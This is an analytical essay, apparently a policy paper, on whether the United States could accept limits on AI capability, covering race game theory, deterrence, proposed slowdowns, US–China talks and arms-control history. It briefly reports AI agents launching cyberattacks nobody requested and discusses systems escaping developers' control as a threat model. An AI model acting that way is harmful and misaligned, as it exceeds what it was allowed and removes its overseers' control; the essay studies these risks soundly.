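Spying does not solve the problem, because America loses its lead if rivals can steal its AI work, and they have more reason to attack if they can't.

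Rendall and colleagues are less sure about war. Leaders who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over computer research that looks harmless. They add that an attack could become more likely if one country's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also report James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, rivals have less reason to attack, but the leading country also gains less from superintelligence.

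The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe is domestic. A company, a project leader or part of the security services that controlled a decisive weapon against other states could also use it against Americans. A race makes this more likely because speed and secrecy take priority over public debate. This is a good reason for a democracy not to race, though it may not persuade the people who expect to control the weapon.

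*Against racing to AGI* adds that alignment would remove only one of five dangers. Even if AI did exactly what its makers wanted, people could misuse it, rivals could start a preventive war, rapid change could overwhelm institutions, and competition could push people to gradually hand over power to machines. A race also undermines safety research. Many researchers work on tests that show when a system is too dangerous, but those tests are of little use if nobody can stop when a system fails one. Doubling the speed of development also halves the time researchers have to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

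The same paper questions whether the winner would get a decisive advantage. To dominate its rivals, a country might need to be 15 steps ahead rather than one. Such a lead is hard to build when rivals can steal models, learn from published ones or sabotage the leader. Very fast AI self-improvement might create the gap, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no country would have the advantage.

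Officials therefore have much less reason to race for a decisive advantage if it is unattainable, and if it is attainable, the dangers are probably severe. Officials who only want the largest AI industry can avoid this problem, because the large, gradual benefits they expect require neither a sudden leap nor a weapon that frightens other nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States could seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their argument therefore counts much more against unchallenged dominance than against American leadership, and a country that wanted only leadership could accept their conclusion and keep most of its AI policy.

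### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and races only out of fear that the other will. An agreement is much easier to keep in a trust dilemma because neither side gains by breaking it.

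*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models when each description applies. The first country to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. Both lose c if either speeds up at the expense of safety. A careful country facing a faster one comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. The gain from speeding up alone, before subtracting c, is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller.

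For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, speeding up alone brings an expected gain of 2. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if they put the shared harm at 1, but not if they put it at 3. Like Roussel and colleagues, the three RAND researchers find that the answer depends on how the danger compares with the winner's advantage.

The two models differ on what a country should do once its rival is racing. In the RAND model, the country should always race too, because the rival has already created the full danger and joining in adds none. In Roussel and colleagues' model, joining in does add danger, because the danger depends on how careful the winner was. A careful leader might still win, and if C is high enough it should hold back. Roussel and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic for loss of control, since a system cannot escape if nobody builds it carelessly. The RAND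 assumption may be more realistic for war or the breakdown of institutions.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with much larger rewards for restraint. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will, so they think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But they chose the numbers only as an illustration, and the follower in the worked case above needs to see an 86% chance.

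*Against racing to AGI* also uses illustrative payoffs. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, a mutual race 2, racing alone 4 and holding back alone 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then make three changes:

1. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1, because of the dangers.
2. They lower the value of racing alone to 3, because the decisive advantage is doubtful.
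3. They raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation could make AI safer and war less likely.

The argument depends mostly on the last change. Before that change, racing is never worse than holding back and sometimes better, because a country gets 3 from either choice if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 by racing if its rival races. The argument therefore holds only if cooperation is possible and quite valuable, which supporters of the race deny.

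The agreement among these papers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Leonard Dung is an author of *Against racing to AGI* and of the preprints by Roussel and colleagues and by Rendall and colleagues. The RAND research, which reaches a more neutral conclusion, is better evidence that the basic structure is right.

### If the careful country stops

The usual argument against a country stopping is that it only hands the decision to someone less careful. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post that disputes this argument, quotes a supporter of racing as saying "there is no pause button". Rendall and colleagues accept part of the argument. They say that if several countries could build superintelligence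 and each judges the risk for itself, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state that puts its own survival first would build superintelligence despite the danger. In the example, American officials think that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. They consider every outcome of China building it as bad as extinction, so they prefer the 10% risk.

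The payoff model supports this reply against a permanent stop by one country. In the worked case, the risk of catastrophe is 15% if both countries race. If the leader pauses alone, the risk falls to about 9%, because the leader still has a 38% chance of winning safely. If the leader gives up for good, the follower always wins and the risk returns to 15%, so the leader loses the race without making anyone safer. If the follower is careless enough to accept a 25% risk, the leader's departure raises the total risk from 20% to 25%.

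But the reply assumes that the United States would be the careful country. No American law requires a developer to stop at a given level of danger, and a Chinese official could use the same argument to justify a Chinese race. The reply also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because its authors do not think any country is certain to race. They expect China to be more likely to race if the United States races than if it holds back.

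A safe American victory would not end the danger either. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race stops when somebody wins, but they acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence. Unless the winner prevented this everywhere and permanently, a careless country could still cause the catastrophe later. Preventing it would take something like the unchallenged dominance that makes other countries afraid of losing.

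The reply is much weaker against an agreement that binds both countries. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a treaty that reduced the chance of China building superintelligence from 20% to 5% would make restraint the safer choice, even for a state that cared only about its own survival. A government unwilling to sign one could still share what its researchers learn about alignment, as Rendall and colleagues also suggest. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Helping a rival control its own systems does not require anyone to slow down, so it is probably compatible with the doctrine.

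### One round, two countries, shared beliefs

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each country chooses only once. Real governments can watch each other and change course, which allows them to punish cheating. Abraham and colleagues test this in a second model, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings good returns in the meantime. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches, which is a reason to agree on it early. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a later RAND paper, adds dangers that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI.

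Governments may also face serious danger before anyone wins the race. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the period of uncertainty before AGI could be riskier than the race itself. None of the models discussed here includes an attack on the leading country before it succeeds.

Restricting the model to two countries probably makes restraint look easier than it is, because Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would leave less room for a moratorium. They also treat each country as a single rational actor, although American policy depends on companies with their own goals and on a president who faces an election every four years. The RAND model assumes that exactly one country builds AGI and leaves the possibility that nobody ever does to future work, a gap that matters for a permanent ceiling.

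The most important simplification is the assumption that both governments agree on C. Suppose the Chinese government puts it at 5 and the American government at 0. In the worked case, the United States would race even if China paused. China would then race too, because a follower facing a racing leader holds back only when C is above 13.4. If the beliefs were reversed, the United States would pause and China would race. Persuading only one government that superintelligence is dangerous therefore does not produce a mutual pause, and could leave that government holding back alone.

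## Temporary restraint that depends on a lead or on China

A government that fears superintelligence more than its rival does may end up holding back alone. Some proposals try to prevent this by having a country hold back only while it is ahead or while its rival also holds back. In principle, such restraint is compatible with American primacy, because Washington could end it before China took the lead.

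### Spending part of a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead in AI, partly for the sake of safety. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" parts of it to get safety right. His plan has roughly four steps:

1. American developers build a comfortable lead over China.
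2. When AI starts to improve itself very quickly, they use some of the lead for extra work on alignment.
3. They reach superintelligence while still ahead.
4. Washington uses its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

The restraint ends when the developers have done the extra work or when the lead is nearly gone. It does not become permanent, because its purpose is to make superintelligence safe enough to build. By the same reasoning, developers who still had doubts when the lead ran out would have to continue, since stopping would let China get ahead.

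Saving the lead for the period of rapid self-improvement makes some sense. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead. If AI capability doubles every four months, American systems are four times as capable as Chinese ones. If it doubles every month, they are 256 times as capable, and a two-month halt would still leave them 64 times as capable. An eight-month halt would use up the lead in either case.

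The American lead seems to be short. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He wants Congress to require developers that train a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If they are about right, even a six-month lead could be enough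 to cover the delay.

Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety work. Lifland thinks keeping it up would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, but he estimates this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because research continues in the meantime. Delaying training by weeks may therefore use up little of a lead.

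Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. Amodei is more optimistic about alignment, so he can expect more from a shorter delay.

Rendall and colleagues have other objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. He seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and that the United States could then frighten China into accepting American safety rules or overthrow its government at an acceptable cost. His fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent applies to an American monopoly too. His plan also requires an American government that considers safety worth part of its lead. Trump's replies to Amodei in September 2026 are the best evidence on whether Washington does.

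### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence in which each power would threaten to disable any rival's AI project that looked like a bid for dominance. Since every power would expect sabotage, none would make the bid. They fear that several powers will otherwise each accept a high risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. They call this "global Russian roulette" in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

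The threat can work only if a government notices the bid in time, can stop it, and convinces its rival that it would try. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt all three. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and experts often misjudge what a system can do. Cyberattacks might not stop a large AI programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country. They think a government might still take that risk, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. But by the time the danger was that obvious, an attack might come too late.

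This restraint ends when one side no longer believes the threat, perhaps because it has learned to hide or protect its data centres. It would also end once better algorithms let people build superintelligence on ordinary computers, because a government cannot threaten to destroy all of those.

Even while the threat holds, it does not limit how capable AI can become. It deters one country from seeking dominance over the others, so two powers that trusted each other could build superintelligence together, or at the same speed, without provoking an attack. Neither approach would keep the systems under control. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems to share this concern. In an essay published on 22 November 2026 and quoted by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

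Deterrence also fits American primacy imperfectly. Because the United States is ahead, its projects are the most likely targets, and Beijing would gain a near-veto over them. An American government might accept this in return for a veto over China's projects if it only wanted to stay ahead, but it could not if it wanted unchallenged dominance, which the threat is meant to prevent.

### Slowing down together

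In a negotiated slowdown, each government would restrain its own developers, allow the other to check, and keep the right to resume if the other cheated. Lifland suggests the following order:

1. The United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious.
2. It tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, such as the deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*.
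3. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens, American developers resume, as slowly as they can without losing. Meanwhile, Washington tries to slow China down.

In the payoff model, the follower needs to be very confident that the leader will pause, and an actual pause would be more convincing than a promise. But if China didn't pause during the talks, the negotiators would have only six months to a year, by Amodei's estimate, before it caught up.

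Lifland's slowdown ends if the talks fail, or if researchers learn with high confidence how to build the most dangerous systems safely. To turn it into a permanent limit, both governments would have to give up the option of resuming the race and the hope of building superintelligence later. The bargain gives them no reason to do either, because the threat to resume deters cheating and the hope of a safe superintelligence is a major reason the wait is acceptable.

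### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

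He thinks slowing down made little sense when campaigners first proposed it in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He proposes what he calls pacing, rather than a halt. Developers would keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

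Amodei proposed starting with evaluators who would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, and he immediately committed Anthropic to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law or other rules prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

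*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei would let democracies slow AI development only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If the United States is 12 months ahead, a one-year slowdown uses up the whole lead. If it is six months ahead, a two-year slowdown fits within the lead only if something also delays China by 18 months.

Amodei's answer is to hold China back. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wanted governments to withhold advanced chips, stop smuggling, and prevent Chinese companies from training their own systems on the output of American models without permission (distillation). He wrote that the democracies' lead should be "as large as possible", and he expected these measures to widen it significantly over three to five years. His proposed slowdown is therefore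 meant to preserve the lead as much as to make use of it.

Several competitors supported him. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and called it "a primary topic" of recent discussions at his company. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter and says that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, thought people were exaggerating the risks.

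Their support did not visibly slow the industry. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. This did not necessarily contradict Hassabis's position, since he had backed a coordinated slowdown and nobody had organized one. The companies wanted the government involved because each had commercial reasons not to slow down alone.

The reaction in China was hostile. The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* quotes an editorial in the state-backed Global Times that called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper thought his real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, found it contradictory to say that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over China. The Russian state outlet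 Sputnik republished his criticism in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

Both outlets have obvious reasons to attack an American critic of the Chinese government, but Xiang has a point. Amodei asks China to accept a slower pace in return for a lower risk of catastrophe, while trying to leave it further behind. Amodei could reply that export controls are there in case China refuses, and that they give it a reason to negotiate. That reply would be stronger if he offered to relax them as part of a deal. Instead, he recommended in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) pursuing coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

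### Trump's replies

Trump answered on 13 September, during a visit to Ireland. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins".

The next day he telephoned Huang during a conference in Los Angeles, called the safety fears "a hoax" and told the audience that robots would not take over the world, according to Garekar. He wrote on social media that the only safeguard the nation needed was a strong and smart president. He also questioned why the leaders of an industry would request rules that could bankrupt them.

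David Sacks, his former AI adviser, suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would protect Anthropic from newer competitors, and pointed out that AI companies could face huge claims for damages after a serious cyberattack. But Sacks also told companies that he would support a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. He objected to the idea that they needed anyone else's permission. His position therefore rules out a pause that the government imposes or organises.

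Trump repeated his refusal on 26 September, two days after hosting Xi Jinping at the White House. He said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared fears about AI with global warming and the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links with Russia, both of which he has called hoaxes. He thought people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

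Asked about working with China, Trump said he would "rather not integrate", and explained, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Taken literally, this rejects sharing technology. A mutual slowdown would not require two countries to show each other how their models work, but they would have to allow some inspection, and Trump's reasoning counts against that too. The remark about brakes is clearer evidence, since it rules out slowing down in general, whatever China does.

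Trump thought the proposed slowdown would sacrifice the American lead, while the Global Times thought it would entrench that lead. Each was right about part of Amodei's proposal, since the slower pace would use up some of the lead and the export controls are meant to make up for that loss.

These replies reject almost exactly the part of Aschenbrenner's plan that needed the government's help. He hoped a lead would give Washington room to be careful, but Trump claimed a large lead and treated it as something to protect. The main counterevidence is his administration's block on two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks in June. The block gave up a little of the lead for safety, but it restricted access to existing models and did not stop anyone from training better ones.

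House Speaker Mike Johnson was less dismissive. He wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but warned that losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security. That position is compatible with limits that would barely reduce the edge, such as the waiting period, but does not support a long pause.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials had planned to discuss the risks of frontier AI in mid-September, according to sources cited by The Standard. Lawmakers and experts hoped that Trump and Xi would reach a larger agreement at their summit. Afterwards Trump said they "didn't spend that much time talking about it". On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue between the two governments about AI.

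If Chinese officials saw American AI agents attacking their networks, they could use the channel to ask whether the American government had ordered the attack or a company had lost control of its system. A quick and credible answer might prevent retaliation. Amodei praised the White House for setting up the channel, but it does not oblige anyone to prevent such incidents.

Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in China in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Without a text, outsiders cannot tell which decisions it covers, or whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wants clear limits on which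 decisions must stay with humans, because commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

The November understanding concerns what armed forces may do with AI and does not limit how capable AI may become. Xi's view that AI must develop under human control could also support a limit on capability, if he thought people could not control systems beyond some level, but the two governments have not said they agreed to such a limit.

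| Measure | What it restricts | Could a country obey it and still build superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Nothing; governments inform each other | Yes |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | How armed forces use AI | Yes |
| Waiting period (Amodei's proposal) | Use of a new model for further AI research, for 60 to 90 days | Yes, some months later |
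| Negotiated slowdown (Lifland's proposal) | The speed of AI development in both countries | Yes, once researchers know how to do it safely |
| Permanent ceiling | How capable any system may be | No |

The waiting period shows that the two kinds of rule can overlap. It formally restricts only what a developer does with a finished model, but if AI does most of the research on its successors, restricting that use also slows the growth of capability. A military rule has no similar effect, because a laboratory does not need an army's permission to train a model. It would also help little after a loss of control, because a system that had escaped its developers' control would act without an officer's approval.

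A government committed to primacy can accept rules on how AI is used much more easily than limits on its capability. The United States can keep a person in charge of its weapons and still have the most powerful AI in the world. Agreement on such rules is therefore weak evidence that the United States or China would accept a limit on capability.

### Whether any lead is large enough

Restraint that depends on a rival is hard to arrange, because a country with a comfortable lead sees little need to bargain, a view Trump expressed on 26 September. Stopping is also difficult for a country that is behind, as China is, because a freeze at present levels would leave it in second place for as long as the agreement lasted.

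Officials in Washington can use a lead of any size as a reason to continue developing AI. Trump says the lead is large, so the United States has no need to open up to China. Johnson worries that the country could lose its lead, so it must be careful about slowing down.

The best argument for restraint on the doctrine's own terms is that a freeze would preserve a lead that is otherwise shrinking. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead now and expects to be only three months ahead in two years if both countries keep competing. A mutual freeze today would keep the lead at nine months. NDTV reports that China has continuously narrowed the gap despite American restrictions. An official who expected the lead to keep shrinking and cared only about staying ahead should want to negotiate early, while the lead is still large.

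China would have the opposite interest. If it expects to catch up, a freeze would keep it from narrowing the gap. Both countries could still want a freeze if each expected to lose ground. This is plausible, since some Chinese developers said in January 2026 that the gap might be widening, while many Americans worry that it is closing. But Trump expects the United States to keep a large lead, so he doesn't have this reason to want a freeze.

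A very large lead would allow a long pause without any agreement. If the United States were five years ahead, it could take the year or two that Amodei requested and remain comfortably in front. But a lead that large may also be the most likely to provoke an attack. Bauschard points out that China could believe its time to act was running out, and he cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

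The strongest case against restraint is that nobody can measure the lead well enough to know how much of it is safe to give up. A government might think it had an eight-month lead when a secret Chinese project had cut it to two. Bauschard adds that a general lead is little evidence of what one side could do to the other. An official who doubts both the measurements and the danger has good reason to keep every month of the lead. The waiting period holds up best against this objection, because it gives up little of the lead and Congress could suspend it if China suddenly caught up.

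The size of the lead therefore determines how long the United States could hold back without being overtaken, but whether it wants to hold back depends mostly on how dangerous officials think superintelligence is. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over AI risks, hopes that people building AI in China will see the same danger, and expects that "mutual slowing" would then be easy. He may be right about researchers in both countries, but their governments would also have to agree, and in September 2026 the American president was calling the danger a hoax.

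The American and Chinese governments can make bargains that depend on each other's conduct. Under a truce reached in 2025, China guaranteed supplies of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and the United States reduced tariffs in return. NDTV reported in September 2026 that the two governments were likely to extend the truce. Each side could easily see whether the minerals arrived and the tariffs stayed down, and could quickly punish the other for breaking the deal. A bargain to slow AI development would need a comparable way for each side to see whether the other's laboratories had slowed.

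## Permanent bans the United States has accepted or refused while ahead

The United States has signed several arms treaties with no end date, some in fields where it led its rivals. It has also refused such limits and withdrawn from one it had accepted. None of these cases involved a technology that might act against its makers, so they cannot settle what Washington would do about superintelligence, but they show what earlier presidents wanted before permanently giving up a weapon.

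### Nixon's decision on biological weapons

By 1969 the United States had a mature biological weapons programme. Army scientists had tested agents on monkeys and on vaccinated volunteers, and had released harmless substitutes in the New York subway to study how an attack would spread. The stocks included over 200 pounds of anthrax, according to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), a collection of declassified documents.

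On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the offensive programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His secret order is now public as the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). It contains four main decisions:

- The United States would renounce every method of biological warfare, including agents that only make people ill, and the defence secretary would recommend how to dispose of the stocks.
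- Scientists could continue research for defence, for example on immunisation, and could study offensive uses as far as they needed to in order to design defences.
- The government would support the principles of a treaty against biological warfare that Britain had drafted that August.
- The CIA would keep watching the biological weapons capabilities of other countries.

In the same order, Nixon kept America's chemical weapons to deter other countries and to retaliate if deterrence failed, though he promised not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first. Officials had compared chemical and biological weapons and thought only the chemical ones were worth having, so a general dislike of poison and disease as weapons does not explain why he gave up the biological ones.

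### Why the weapons seemed expendable

The order gives no reasons, but related documents give several. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who knew national security adviser Henry Kissinger from Harvard, sent him studies arguing that biological weapons were very risky and of limited use. A biological attack takes days to work and depends on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons for retaliation. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled Nixon saying that the United States would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon also warned publicly that the consequences of biological warfare might be uncontrollable.

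Meselson drew another argument from a 1963 visit to Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research centre. A colonel showed him a building for making anthrax spores and explained that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason to stop. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he says it is in America's interest to "keep strategic weapons so expensive that nobody could afford them but us". If the Army proved that anthrax worked as a strategic weapon, much poorer countries could copy it, and the United States would lose some of the advantage its nuclear arsenal gave it.

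A believer in American primacy could accept this argument for restraint, since it does not rely on trust or shared humanity. However, Meselson was describing his own success more than 50 years later, and the order does not show that his argument was decisive.

Politics mattered too. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the programmes, which the Vietnam War had made more controversial. The ambassador to the United Nations warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty without a settled policy, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. It also helped that Laird was willing to give up his own department's weapons. By November, State Department officials recommended supporting his position, which was to keep only defensive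 research and guard against technological surprise.

Nixon's decision on toxins, a few months later, was even more political. Toxins are poisons made by living things, but chemists can also make them, so it was unclear whether the ban covered them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them, and Meselson thought the Chiefs disliked setting a precedent of giving up anything. Nixon gave up all toxins. Meselson said Kissinger told him that only one section of Meselson's paper had mattered to the President, the one about the President's authority and credibility. It quoted a newspaper editorial writer who asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism.

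### A treaty without inspectors

Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer biological weapons. Under Article XIII the treaty is of "unlimited duration", but a country may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1997, contains nearly the same clause, with 90 days' notice. Such treaties are about as close to a permanent ceiling as arms control gets. They never expire and set no conditions for lifting the bans, but any member can leave for reasons it judges itself.

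The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons until 1971. The two superpowers then removed a ban on research and the provisions for on-site inspection from the British draft, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. Nixon (1969) had said he would seek "necessary safeguards" in the treaty, but he accepted one under which nobody could check compliance.

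The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. Testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) describes 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and others under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The first major defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, left in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992 (CISSM (2019) lists both). The CIA had watched for 20 years, as Nixon ordered, but only insiders revealed how large the programme was. In January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed Russia's commitment to the treaty, and that year he told Western leaders about the programme and banned it by decree, according to the Federation of American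 Scientists.

Nobody has fully explained why the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty in 1972. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* discusses a 900-page study by historians who could not establish the purpose of the weapons or even whom they were meant for. Wampler thinks American behaviour probably contributed. The CIA had kept a small stock of agents in violation of Nixon's order, including 100 grams of anthrax, and the exception for defensive research made the renunciation harder to believe. But Senate investigators exposed the CIA's stock only in 1975, too late to explain the Soviet expansion.

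An opponent of any ban on superintelligence can fairly cite the history of the biological weapons ban. The United States gave up its weapons first and signed a treaty without inspections, and the Soviet Union deceived it for 17 years. Yet the deception did the United States little harm. American nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet attack, and the worst known accident, an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, killed Soviet citizens. The United States has remained in the treaty. Misjudging a rival's intentions might be more dangerous for a president who gave up superintelligence than it was for Nixon.

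The United States also gave up little in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Missiles launched from the ground were more accurate and easier to command than bombs in orbit, and the treaty allows them to pass through space. The treaty has no end date, though a country can leave with a year's notice. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile that could fly part of an orbit before coming down. American officials chose not to call this a violation, since the missile never completed an orbit.

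### The Baruch Plan

The United States gave up very little in 1967 and 1969, but in 1946 it had offered to give up much more. It was then the only country with atomic bombs and had about nine. That June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to eliminate atomic bombs.

Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over what it knew about producing atomic energy.

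The order of these steps was the main problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to foreign inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. Even after disarmament, American scientists would have known how to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union would not yet have made one. President Harry Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. In December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

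Historians disagree about whether Truman and Baruch expected the plan to succeed. If they were sincere, the plan shows that a leading country can offer to give up even a decisive weapon. But the United States would have given up its lead only at the plan's final stage, and the Soviet Union, which was behind, had little reason to trust it until then. Chinese critics made a similar complaint in 2026, when Amodei asked for both slower AI development and tighter export controls.

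### Nuclear tests and missile defences

A nuclear test ban appealed to some American officials because it might preserve a lead. In 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower's science advisers argued that the United States was ahead in nuclear warhead design and would stay ahead if everyone stopped testing. The physicist Edward Teller and others replied that the Soviet Union could test secretly underground and catch up.

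The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing nuclear weapons by early November 1958. They had no treaty, and Eisenhower had offered to stop for only a year at a time. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume, though it did not. On 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would resume testing, the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that included the most powerful nuclear explosion in history. It had evidently been preparing for months. Two weeks later the United States resumed testing underground.

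Two years later the same three governments agreed to a permanent ban, but only on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which other countries could detect from far away. They could still develop new warheads by testing underground. A treaty to ban all tests came in 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The United States had by then carried out more tests than any other country, so the treaty's supporters could again argue that a ban would lock in an American advantage. Opponents had doubts that had little to do with the size of the lead. They doubted that inspectors would catch small tests and that old warheads would remain reliable without further testing.

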